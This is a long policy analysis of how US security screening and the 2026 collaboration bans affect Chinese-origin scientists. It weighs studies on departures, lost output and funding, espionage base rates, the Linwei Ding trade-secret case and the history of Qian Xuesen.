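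Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, listed 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 US universities in the summer of 2024 and found that about half had started within the previous seven years. Wang concludes that tensions with China have made it harder to keep mid- and late-career professors.

The data do not really support that. The list includes only people who were still there in 2024, so it cannot show who left. It also implies that the group grew by about 10% a year. At that rate, about half the members would have joined in the last seven years even if no one had left. Wang acknowledges that a snapshot cannot establish causes. The list does show that American universities hired about 500 of these professors after the China Initiative began, and that nearly half of the newest ones work on AI.

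### Push and pull

Some researchers would have left whatever the United States did, because China had become a better place to do science. In 2006, China began setting up programmes to recruit scientists from abroad. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a 2026 study of scientists who published in elite journals, which found that the number moving to China from abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. More than half of all those who returned came from the United States. Stronger scientists also became more likely to return than weaker ones, though this change was almost entirely in chemistry.

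According to the same summary, the share of Chinese doctoral graduates still in the United States five years later has fallen from over 90% in the early 2000s to about 83%. But Flynn and colleagues cite an official rate of 83% for 2012 graduates. If the two figures measure the same thing, most of the fall happened among people who graduated long before the China Initiative.

Pay is probably not China's main attraction, at least for engineers. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley often still pays two or three times as much as big Chinese technology firms. For academics, China offers large research budgets, prestige and the chance to work at the frontier in fields such as AI and robotics.

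Family is another reason Chinese students return home. *Coming Home*, a blog post by Kim for the Institute for China-America Studies, cites a 2024 survey in which Chinese graduate students in science and engineering were split roughly evenly between staying and returning. Of those who planned to return, 41% gave family reunification as their main reason, more than any other. Many are only children with aging parents.

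Multicultural Insights (2024), which conducted the survey, also found that students who had experienced discrimination were more likely to plan to return. At least 60% reported discrimination, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Kim contrasts the even split with the 87% of Chinese doctoral graduates from 2005 to 2015 who intended to stay. The comparison overstates the change, because the later survey included students pursuing other degrees and asked them earlier in their careers.

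Some people also leave because they cannot stay. China Data Lab's *How do former Chinese students feel about their time studying in America?* reports that more former students, especially undergraduates, were trying and failing to find a job or another way to remain.

Where people went is partial evidence of whether they were pushed away from the United States or pulled elsewhere. Students who avoided the United States after 2016 mostly chose other English-speaking countries, which suggests that America had become less attractive to them, not that China had become more so. Established scientists increasingly went to China, where most of the pull factors are. Their destination alone does not show that they were pulled there, however, because a Chinese-born scientist who leaves out of fear may well also choose China for reasons of language and family.

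The pandemic makes the figures for 2020 and 2021 especially hard to interpret. Both countries restricted entry in early 2020, which kept some researchers from travelling and separated others from their families. Hostility towards Asian Americans also grew. Xie and colleagues' data run to 2021, so much of the increase they report after 2018 falls in this period.

Since 2025, the US government has made broader changes that affect researchers of every nationality, cutting research funding and introducing a $100,000 fee for new H-1B work visas. AAU's *Scientific Talent in America* (2026), a factsheet from an association of leading research universities, reports that the number of new international students fell by 17% in autumn 2025. It adds that the funding cuts had led universities to reduce or pause graduate admissions, so some students did not come because there was no place for them.

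In a 2026 survey of 1,000 NIH-funded researchers by the health news site STAT, summarised by ITIF, 13% said their labs had lost researchers to other countries because of NIH funding changes, and 14% said immigration policies had forced people to turn down offers. Harvard Chan School describes similar answers in a Boston Globe survey of NIH grantees in Massachusetts. Neither summary separates Chinese researchers from others.

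Reports on Chinese scientists mostly list individual moves. Kim counts at least 85 scientists and engineers who left the United States for full-time posts at Chinese research institutions between early 2024 and late 2025, more than half of them in 2025. Times Higher Education reports more than a dozen departures by very prominent scientists in the first eight months of 2026. Such lists leave out most ordinary researchers, since Xie and colleagues found 1,490 moves to China in 2021 alone in their preprint. In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) doubt that the return of famous scientists damages the United States as much as many people think.

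Other researchers in the United States also want to leave. AAU cites a *Nature* poll from March 2025 in which more than 75% of roughly 1,600 scientists in the country were considering leaving, a larger share than among the Chinese-origin faculty whom Xie and colleagues had surveyed three years earlier. Measuring how much nationality-based screening has added to departures since 2025 would require comparing Chinese researchers' departures with those of their colleagues, as Flynn and colleagues did for the years up to 2019.

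## Lost collaborations, funding and output

Most Chinese-origin researchers have stayed in the United States, but scientists can lose research work without moving. The loss often starts when they drop a collaborator in China or avoid approaching one.

### How a dropped partnership costs output

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, interviewed 12 scientists at five institutions about what had changed since NIH began its inquiries in 2018. NIH had suspended funding for two of them for several years, and one had nearly closed their laboratory. Others had not lost grants but felt they had to choose between federal money and their Chinese partners. Keeping both was legal, but a reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. Joint projects also required frequent checks with university administrators because the rules kept changing.

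Many of the scientists had recruited graduate students and postdocs through their Chinese colleagues, and several relied on equipment or laboratories in China, so giving up a partner could also mean losing access to recruits or facilities. Several moved to new topics. Two felt they had done their best research with Chinese colleagues and worried that their future work would matter less.

A 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at top US universities gives some idea of how common this is, which twelve interviews are too few to show. Of those who had done research involving China in the previous three years, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. Of that 16%, about 61% said they wanted to distance themselves from their Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative. The survey question did not cover partnerships that never began.

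### US life scientists with Chinese partners

Jia and colleagues measured the effect on output with a difference-in-differences study of US life scientists who lead research projects. They compared an affected group of 35,140 scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published with partners in other foreign countries but with no one in China up to 2018. The study covers 2015 to 2021 and treats 2019 as the first affected year.

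Citations fell steeply in both groups because recent papers have had less time to be cited. The unadjusted average for a year's papers fell from 384 citations to 147 for scientists with Chinese partners, and from 114 to 48 for the others. The China group therefore kept 38% of its earlier figure and the comparison group 42%, leaving the China group about 9% below where it would have been had it followed the comparison group's trend. After adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues estimated the loss at 10.5%.

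The number of papers in PubMed, the main biomedical database, fell by only about 2% relative to the comparison group. For a scientist who used to publish six papers a year, that is about one fewer every eight years.

Citations also fell for work that did not involve China. Appendix figures in the working-paper version, *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), imply that citations fell by roughly 37% for papers with Chinese co-authors, 11% for papers with other foreign co-authors and 3% for purely American papers. The 37% figure is probably too high, because the comparison group by definition had no Chinese partners until 2018 and its joint work with China could only grow after that. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that scientists made up for lost Chinese partners by working more with other countries.

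Most of this must be a chilling effect, because the number of scientists NIH named is less than 1% of the size of the China group. Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations also did no worse than those elsewhere.

### Chinese researchers with American partners

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compares 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied heavily on European ones. Nobody in either group had co-authors from the other region. The paper is a revision of *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023).

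After 2018, the researchers with American partners published only slightly fewer papers than the comparison group. But their citations fell by 6%, and their papers in the most-cited 5% of journals by about 9%. The effect was largest for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominate.

These researchers became about 7% less likely to gain a new or short-term American co-author, but they were as likely as before to gain a new co-author overall. The replacements had weaker publication records, which probably explains why the quality of the researchers' papers fell more than the number.

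Aghion and colleagues also estimate how much a Chinese scientist's output falls after losing one American co-author. For a paper with four authors, the simplest guess is a loss of a quarter of a paper. The estimated loss in top journals is four times that, or one full paper, as if each American co-author had been essential.

Aghion and colleagues extend this result to the whole country and calculate that Chinese researchers published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 72,000, but lost only 4% of their total output. These national figures are much less reliable than the comparison between the two groups, because they depend on the assumptions that the crackdown caused the entire fall in joint papers after 2018 and that each lost partnership harmed other researchers as much as those in the sample. Aghion and colleagues also report that a similar study by Li and Wang found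 a much smaller effect per researcher.

Flynn and colleagues, described above, found no significant change in the output of China-based researchers who had relied on American science. But they identified those researchers by their citations. A scientist in Wuhan can still read American papers after losing an American co-author, so both results may be right.

### Funding, exits and changes of topic

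Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, extended the question from life sciences to science and engineering, and from papers to grants. Their affected group had published at least three papers with Chinese scientists between 2009 and 2013 and had led or co-led at least one grant. They matched 6,926 of these scientists to 13,685 others who were similar in field, career stage, funding, output and citations, but whose foreign collaborators were all from countries other than China.

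The study estimates that after 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5% less US federal funding per year than the matched group. Some of them clearly lost funding, but this figure probably exaggerates how much money the group lost. It is based on the logarithm of each person's yearly funding, and many people evidently had none in some years. On a logarithmic scale, going from a small grant to nothing counts for far more than halving a large one. The estimated fall in the number of federal grants is only about 2 to 3%.

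The study does not show whether reviewers rejected these scientists or the scientists stopped applying. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, many Chinese-origin faculty wished to avoid federal grants, which suggests that at least some stopped applying.

More of the scientists with Chinese partners also stopped publishing. By the end of 2021, 92% were still active, compared with 95% of the matched group. The two groups had been level before 2019. People of Asian descent made up 56% of the China group but 64% of those who stopped. The study's averages also imply that the China group's output fell by about 8% relative to the matched group. This is well above the 2% that Jia and colleagues found, perhaps because three joint papers indicate a closer tie than one, or because life scientists were less affected than engineers and physicists.

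Some scientists responded by changing topic, as Gang Chen did. Li and colleagues measured such changes by comparing the journals a scientist cited in new papers with those cited earlier, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no journals in common). The average shift attributable to the tensions was only 0.01, compared with a typical score of about 0.5, so most scientists hardly changed topic, or only a few changed substantially.

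Those who did change topic seem to have protected their funding. Among scientists who switched, the China group did about as well as the matched group in federal funding, and the losses were concentrated among those who stayed with their old subject. But switching did not help everyone:

- **Scientists of Asian descent** gained no significant protection.
- **Junior scientists** gained none either, although they seemed more inclined to switch. Senior scientists had lost more funding to begin with, and switching did help them.
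- **Scientists in high-risk fields**, such as nanotechnology, particle physics and electronics, lost even more funding if they switched.

"High-risk" here means a field in which an above-average share of scientists stopped publishing, so the category depends partly on the harm it is supposed to predict. Scientists also chose whether to switch topics, and those with savings, tenure or a good second idea may have been more likely both to switch and to win grants anyway. Li and colleagues did check that scientists switched before their next grant arrived, which makes it less likely that the new grants caused the switch.

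### Could the pandemic explain the losses?

The studies by Jia and Li include the pandemic years, so China's longer border closure could explain part of the difference between the groups they compare. A scientist with a partner in Wuhan would have gone without visits, samples and students for longer than one with a partner in Munich.

Jia and colleagues report that the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and that leaving out papers about COVID-19 did not change the result. The decline was also larger in fields that depended more on NIH funding and in those with more US–China collaboration.

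The timing is less convincing than it looks, because a paper from 2019 receives most of its citations in 2020 and later. Closed borders would also have most harmed the fields with the most US–China collaboration. The NIH pattern is better evidence, because closed borders would not obviously do more harm in fields that rely on NIH funding.

Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns*, found that papers with both Chinese and American authors fell from 2.71% of the world's publications in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021, while joint papers between China and the European Union (including the UK) continued to increase. If China's closed borders had been the main cause of the decline, work with Europe should have fallen too.

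Wagner and Cai also cite the timing of the decline as evidence, but their figures show US–China collaboration rising until 2019 and falling in 2020 and 2021. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, also puts the peak in technical fields in 2019. The comparison with Europe is therefore the better argument.

The study by Aghion and colleagues has the same strength, because both of its groups faced the same border closure. Of the three studies, its results are the hardest to explain by the pandemic. The pandemic could more easily explain the results of Li and colleagues, because their data run to 2023 and their yearly adjustments remove only shocks that affected both groups equally. Still, China's border closure would have affected American grants only indirectly.

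Changes in the affiliations that scientists list may explain some of the measured decline in US–China collaboration. A paper can count as a US–China collaboration because a single author has posts in both countries. Wagner and Cai found that such authors became much rarer between 2018 and 2021. Because NIH used the affiliations on papers to find undisclosed posts, some scientists may have given up a nominal second post, or stopped listing it, without changing their research.

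On the other hand, the estimates may be too small. The comparison group used by Jia and colleagues includes about 9,000 scientists with Asian surnames. Some of them may have lost output too, as researchers without ties to China did in the study by Flynn and colleagues. The NIH inquiries and the China Initiative also began within three months of each other, and none of the studies can separate their effects.

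### What citations can show

A citation shows that another scientist knew about a paper and may have found it useful. Citations averaged over thousands of scientists measure influence reasonably well, but they measure quality less well because they also depend on who knows the authors and wants to cite them.

Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay found in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese Scientific Giants?* that papers by Chinese chemists receive 28% fewer citations from US researchers than papers of comparable quality from other countries. Chinese chemists with unusually deep American networks could partly overcome this gap. Losing a partnership may therefore reduce citations even if the science is just as good, because fewer researchers in the other country hear of the work.

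Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the scientists they studied wrote weaker papers or whether others became less willing to cite them. The number of papers these scientists published in the top 100 journals barely changed, which suggests that editors and reviewers saw little decline in quality. In China, by contrast, the affected researchers published fewer papers in top journals and had weaker co-authors, so the evidence that quality fell is stronger for China than for the United States.

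Citations also do not count experiments that nobody started, and they are weak evidence of whether research led to a drug or a product.

### The 2026 turn from review to prohibition

All these losses happened while most collaboration with China was still legal. The NSF letter of 8 July 2026 would forbid much of it on NSF-funded projects. The policy draws on 12 lists of restricted parties, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* adds that the Departments of Commerce, Treasury, State and War (formerly Defense) maintain these lists. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won’t Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) names Nanjing University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and the University of Science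 and Technology of China among the listed institutions.

The ban on joint research applies only to NSF-funded projects, so a professor could in principle still work with Nanjing using other funding. The bans on holding a post at a listed institution or taking its research funding apply regardless of the project, for as long as the NSF award lasts.

When they submit a proposal, researchers and their universities would have to certify that they comply, according to Northeastern University's *NSF to Bar Funded Collaboration with Entities on U.S. Restricted Parties Lists* (2026). Steptoe warns that mistakes could bring liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue those who obtain its money through false statements.

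NSF says the change is needed because its current policies do not adequately address the national security and foreign policy risks of these collaborations. In *Moolenaar* (2026), the House Select Committee on China welcomed the change as a commonsense protection for taxpayer-funded research. The Defense Department took similar action earlier in 2026.

A ban based on a list also gives scientists more certainty than the case-by-case review it replaces, under which a professor cannot be sure that a project that looks acceptable today will not count against them later. But the certification is another form on which researchers could make a mistake, and fear of such mistakes was already the main reason Chinese-origin faculty wanted to avoid federal grants.

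The main objection is that the ban treats all work with a listed university alike, so it would prohibit a joint study of earthquakes as well as one on missile guidance. Chinese official media also object. In the state newspaper article *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation*, Tang (2026) writes that the ban would shut out hundreds of Chinese firms and research institutions.

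It is unclear whether the policy was in force in December 2026. Inside Higher Ed reported a start date of 1 October, but the University of Kentucky still called the policy forthcoming in a reminder sent some time after 4 August.

### Extending the Wolf Amendment to all federal grants

The proposed grants rule from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would go further. It is modeled on the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has attached to NASA's budget every year since 2011. According to *OMB Moves The Wolf Amendment Government-Wide* (Klein, 2026), the amendment bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without a certification involving the FBI. It also applies to the White House science office. The failed prosecution of Anming Hu was based on this restriction.

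OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) appeared on 29 May. OMB issued it with 41 other agencies and departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). One clause would extend the Wolf Amendment's limits in three ways:

- **Money.** The limits would apply to all federal grants and other financial assistance. Schwabe's *New Grant Regulations from OMB* notes that this includes travel and indirect costs, the share of a grant that pays for buildings and administration.
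- **Type of project.** The clause covers multilateral as well as bilateral work, so adding a German partner would not make a project with China acceptable.
- **Countries.** Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026) quotes wording that covers any "foreign adversary" or "country of particular concern". In US law the second term usually means a state that severely violates religious freedom, so the ban could reach countries that are not technological rivals.

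Even permitted foreign work would need more justification. Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026) reports that agencies would have to consider whether a project's international element was scientifically necessary, drew on unique foreign resources and strengthened US capabilities. This suggests the government wants foreign collaboration to be an exception that applicants must justify.

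The proposed rule drew almost half a million responses and threats of lawsuits from opponents, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Much of the opposition has little to do with China, because the rule would also change how agencies choose and cancel grants. Salem (2026), in *New Trump administration rules on federal science funding*, objects mainly that political appointees could override peer review, and lists the limits on foreign collaboration as one of several other harms. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reports critics' warnings that the US and Chinese scientific communities could come close to a "near-complete decoupling".

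The rule was still a proposal on 7 December 2026, when *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) described experts' objections to it. Congress had blocked the rule, but the block was due to expire on 11 December. The rule had been planned to apply to new awards after 1 October, a date that had already passed.

The U.S. Congress could also impose a ban through the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, which has versions in both chambers. The bill would prohibit using federal research money to collaborate with an entity on a government restricted list or with individuals associated with such an entity.

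### How close these rules come to a nationality test

Like the NSF policy, the OMB rule does not turn on citizenship. It depends on the partner's country or institution. The difference matters for people who work outside their own country:

| Possible partner for a US grant holder | NSF policy | Proposed OMB rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen at a listed Chinese university | Barred | Barred |
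| Chinese citizen at an unlisted Chinese university | Allowed | Probably barred |
| Canadian employed by a listed Chinese university | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese citizen employed by a Canadian university | Allowed | Allowed |

Most scientists at Chinese universities are Chinese citizens, so both rules would mainly affect them. Chinese-born scientists in the United States would also lose more than their colleagues, because they are more likely to have collaborators in China. In Jia and colleagues' sample, 28.5% of scientists with collaborators in China had Asian surnames, compared with 11.5% of the comparison group.

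Institutions may also apply such a rule more broadly than its text requires. A cautious university might discourage a Chinese postdoc from joining a federal project even if the postdoc has no tie to a listed institution. NASA, which has worked under the Wolf Amendment since 2011, reportedly went as far as locking out Chinese nationals in 2025, as described earlier.

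## What nationality checks gain in security

Researchers can estimate how many papers and scientists the United States has lost, but they can't count the thefts that screening prevented. Any estimate of the security gain has to start from how common theft is, how much harm it does and how well a check identifies thieves.

### The case for screening

US agencies have said for years that foreign governments direct people to collect technology. According to GAO, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2019 and 2020 that the Chinese government uses some professors and students, mostly postgraduates and postdocs in science and engineering, to collect intellectual property at American universities. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a law review article, quotes the FBI director as saying in 2018 that almost every field office had seen this. An immigration enforcement official told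 Congress in 2019 that Russia and Iran also exploit open universities to obtain controlled technology illegally.

Chinese law is another reason to consider citizenship. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A researcher with no wish to spy could face a demand that is dangerous to refuse, especially with family in China. An affiliation check would miss this person, who has no suspicious employer or funder. But most nationality checks exempt naturalised Americans, even though officials can put pressure on their relatives too. It is also unclear from the law's text how often officials make such demands of scientists abroad.

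Chinese talent programmes give researchers a financial motive for misconduct, and some recruits hide their duties to a Chinese institution from their American employer. NIH warned universities in 2018 that these programmes can lead researchers to divert intellectual property and federally funded work. China has more than 200 of them, according to *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), a study for the libertarian Cato Institute. The best known, Thousand Talents, aimed to recruit 2,000 people and had reportedly attracted more than 7,000 by 2017. Nowrasteh found only fragmentary evidence that China uses the rewards for returning scientists to encourage theft.

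A single theft can also do a lot of harm. In a study Nowrasteh describes, the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched East German intelligence reports to the West German industries they came from. They estimated that without industrial espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A relatively small number of high-quality reports accounted for the gains. If AI theft is similar, a check that stops one serious thief in ten years could be worth more than one that stops a hundred minor leaks.

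East Germany's gains did not last, because spying displaced its own research and the stolen secrets eventually became too advanced for its factories to use. China's technology industry is far stronger, so it could probably use more of what it obtained. A nationality check would have done little to protect West Germany, which treated East Germans as its own citizens.

The last argument for nationality checks is that they deter theft. A foreign intelligence service that expects checks may not send a weak candidate, and a student tempted to copy files may decide against it. There is no record of either decision. Consular officers refused fewer than 2% of the applicants they sent for a Visas Mantis check, which could mean that the check deterred most would-be thieves or that there were few to begin with. Without a way to measure deterrence, the same argument would support any check, however strict.

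### Linwei Ding and Google's AI chips

In one AI theft case, prosecutors proved in court that Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, stole trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of them to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. They covered Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He later founded his own, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai.

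In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, though the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone. Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), and is appealing.

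A nationality check when Google hired Ding in 2019 would probably not have stopped the theft. He already had a master's degree from an American university and had worked for two American chip-design companies. The Wire China dates his first messages with a recruiter in China to August 2020, so a background check in 2019 would have found little. He was then in the final stages of getting a green card, and he apparently had one by the time of his trial. If he received it before May 2022, the deemed-export rules no longer applied to him when he began copying.

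A rule that kept all Chinese nationals out of such jobs would have stopped Ding, but it would also have excluded every Chinese colleague who stole nothing. Repeated reviews that covered permanent residents, like those at the Energy Department's laboratories, might have uncovered his business in Beijing, but only if he had disclosed it or the reviewers had looked beyond his forms.

Google had better evidence in its own records. While Ding was in China, an intern swiped Ding's badge in California to make it look as though he was at the office. His laptop's internet address showed where he really was, but Google did not compare it with the badge records. That check would work on a thief of any nationality. In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned him, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed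 the case. Google suspended his access later that month, after an outsider told the company about his presentation to investors in Beijing.

### How common spies are

Nowrasteh tried to count every identified spy who worked on American soil from 1990 to 2019, whether against the government or a private organisation, and found 1,485. The definition is broad and includes fugitives and people awaiting trial as well as those convicted. It also includes 815 people who broke the Arms Export Control Act, 281 of whom supplied people in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals. The figures without arms-export cases are therefore more relevant to research.

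| Country of birth | All identified spies | Without arms-export cases | Yearly chance of being an identified spy, without arms-export cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All foreign countries | 890 | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| China | 184 | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Iran | 84 | 60 | 1 in 168,000 |
| Taiwan | 41 | 27 | 1 in 785,000 |
| Russia | 35 | 19 | 1 in 919,000 |
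| India | 26 | 14 | 1 in 5.1 million |

By these figures, someone born in China was about 42 times as likely as someone born in the United States to be an identified spy. Country of birth is therefore of some use to an investigator, but it is very weak evidence about any one person, because in a given year there were about 614,000 Chinese-born people for each identified spy.

Nowrasteh's rates are based on population figures that include temporary visitors, most of whom never have access to trade secrets, so the rate among engineers with access to valuable designs must be higher. The study also counts people by birthplace, so its Chinese-born spies include some naturalised Americans who would pass a citizenship check. Universities were the victims in only four of the 1,485 cases, which may mean that they lose little to spying or that they rarely notice it.

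Convictions understate theft for several reasons. The most skilled spies are the least likely to be caught. Ding copied files for months before Google noticed, and a company that does notice may dismiss the employee quietly. Prosecutors need evidence they can show in open court, and some suspects leave the country before they can be prosecuted. Nowrasteh mentions Liu Ruopeng, who was accused of taking research secrets from Duke University and building a successful company on them in China, but was never charged. The count also leaves out hackers who worked from abroad.

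Other biases inflate the figures for China. Investigators who look mainly for Chinese spies will find more of them, while spies from friendly countries such as Israel and France may receive only a warning. Some defendants are innocent. Nobody knows what share of spies the authorities identify, but if it is only one in a hundred, the yearly rate of spying among Chinese-born people, excluding arms cases, would be about 1 in 6,000.

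### A worked example

In this invented example, a computing cluster has 5,000 foreign users, five of whom intend to steal something. That rate, 1 in 1,000, is about six times the 1 in 6,000 above, to allow for the users having better access than most people. A screen catches 60% of the thieves and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

The screening finds three of the five thieves among 5,000 users. It also flags 2% of the 4,995 harmless users, or about 100 people, so about 3% of the 103 people flagged are thieves. The two thieves it misses now have a clean result on file.

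The screen seems accurate, since it is right about 98% of harmless people. But there are 999 of them for every thief, so even a small error rate produces far more false positives than real finds. If *p* is the base rate, the share of flagged people who are thieves is

0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

With the same screen and the same 5,000 users, the result changes as follows:

| Users who intend theft | Thieves found | Harmless people flagged | Thieves as a share of those flagged |
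|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 on average | 100 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| 50 | 30 | 99 | 23% |
| 500 | 300 | 90 | 77% |

About 160 of the 5,000 users would have to be thieves before half the flags were correct.

The screen can still be useful with a 3% hit rate. Someone it flags is about 29 times as likely to be a thief as the average user, which is a good reason to interview them or look more closely at their activity. It is a much weaker reason to refuse them access to the cluster, since that would turn away 33 harmless people for each thief.

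Flagging fewer harmless users raises the share of flagged users who are thieves far more than catching more thieves does. A screen that caught all five thieves would raise that share from 3% to only 5%. One that still caught three but wrongly flagged 0.2% instead of 2% of harmless users would raise it to 23%.

A check based only on nationality is much cruder than this screen. Suppose that 1,000 of the users come from countries of concern, including four of the five thieves. Refusing all 1,000 would stop one more thief than the screen did, but 996 of the people refused (99.6%) would be harmless.

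The 60% figure may be too high. No agency appears to have published the share of thieves that a real nationality check catches, and Ding would probably have passed one in 2019.

### How agencies judge which universities are at risk

A screen works better if it concentrates on a group with a higher base rate, so it matters how well the government knows where the risk is. The GAO report on export controls from 2022 examined how three agencies choose which universities to visit and warn about technology theft:

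- **The Commerce Department** had identified no risk factors. Its field offices relied on leads, local knowledge and other agencies.
- **Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE)** had ranked about 150 universities by a single factor, but had contacted only five field offices about the results.
- **The FBI** had sent data on universities to all 56 of its field offices, also based on a single factor, which GAO thought might not reflect the risk accurately.

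GAO could not disclose which factors ICE and the FBI used, because the State Department considered that information sensitive. GAO recommended that all three agencies consider more factors and review them regularly, and they agreed.

GAO also compiled ten examples of possible risk factors, one of which is being a citizen of a country of concern. Four others also concern the person: studying at graduate level or above, working in a sensitive field, taking money from a foreign entity of concern, and being associated with such an entity. The remaining five concern the university, such as whether it has export-controlled technology on campus or is developing something that a foreign rival wants.

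Combining nationality with other factors can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose that 100 of the cluster's 5,000 users are citizens of a country of concern, work in a sensitive field and take money from a suspect institution, and that two of these 100 are thieves. If the earlier screen were applied only to this group, it would flag about three people, and on average 38% of its flags would be correct. It would flag many fewer harmless people than a broader screen, but other defences would have to catch the three thieves outside the group.

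In *How hostile nations use US legal residency to spy*, Schindler, a former National Security Agency analyst, argues for more scrutiny of immigrants from the countries that spy most on the United States. His case also rests on more than citizenship. His example is a man named Rahmati, who had worked for Iran's Revolutionary Guard before he immigrated. An affiliation check could have caught this past job. Schindler does not think Rahmati came as a spy, but he argues that the job should have alarmed officials.

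### Citizens and other routes

China also recruits people a nationality check would never examine. Of the 276 people in Nowrasteh's database who spied for China, 171 were born there, 65 in the United States, 20 in Taiwan and 20 elsewhere. Even a perfect check on everyone born in China would have missed 38% of these spies. Those born in the United States included Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, and Ron Hansen, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer. Both had held jobs that require far more vetting than a university post. Herbig (2008) reports in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* that a Defense Department research centre had files on 173 American citizens involved in espionage.

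If screening made foreign nationals harder to use, intelligence recruiters could approach more U.S. citizens instead, which would cancel part of the security gain. Citizens would probably be harder to recruit, since most Americans have no relatives in China and no legal duty to help its intelligence services.

A rival can also get the same knowledge without recruiting an insider, by hacking a company, reading its published papers or hiring its former employees. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions two other routes that worry Washington: smuggling AI chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The Department of Homeland Security predicted in 2020 that China would probably change its methods because the US government had learned how China exploited universities.

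These routes cannot fully replace a person. Hackers who steal a design file do not get the judgement of an engineer who has made the design work. An expert witness for Ding's defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents at issue in the trial. One of East Germany's most successful spies asked his case officer why the country couldn't use the excellent technology he was sending. This supports BIS's argument for screening people, but much skill is transferred legally. When a Chinese business partner asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that Google's documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once an employee had left.

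### Qian Xuesen

If knowledge is mostly skill, expelling a skilled person can give that person's knowledge to a rival country. The usual example is Qian Xuesen, who came to the United States from China as a student in 1935. He earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and worked on American military rockets during the Second World War.

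In 1950, the year after the Communists took power in China, the US government withdrew Qian's security clearance because it suspected he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. Qian, who had applied for American citizenship, decided to leave for China. Officials then detained him and restricted his movements for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in 1955, during talks with China about American prisoners. In China he led the early missile programme and, according to The Wire China, helped develop the country's first satellite and intercontinental ballistic missile.

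Historians dispute how much of this the United States brought on itself. Qian denied having been a party member, and the evidence is contested. A congressional committee alleged in 1999 that he had been a spy, but biographers have found no good evidence of that. He might have returned to China anyway, since he had thought about it before he lost his clearance. It is also unclear how much he sped up China's missile programme, because the Soviet Union supplied missiles and advisers until 1960 and many other engineers worked on the programme.

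The Qian case is only one example, and it involved suspected political ties as well as nationality. It applies best to measures that remove people who already have skills and access, as the GATE Act reportedly would. A student refused a visa has not yet learned anything in an American laboratory, although many of the Chinese students who stayed away after 2016 seem to have trained in other English-speaking countries instead. Keeping an expert also has risks, because the expert may be passing on secrets or may return home later with more up-to-date knowledge.

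### Layered defence and the rival's costs

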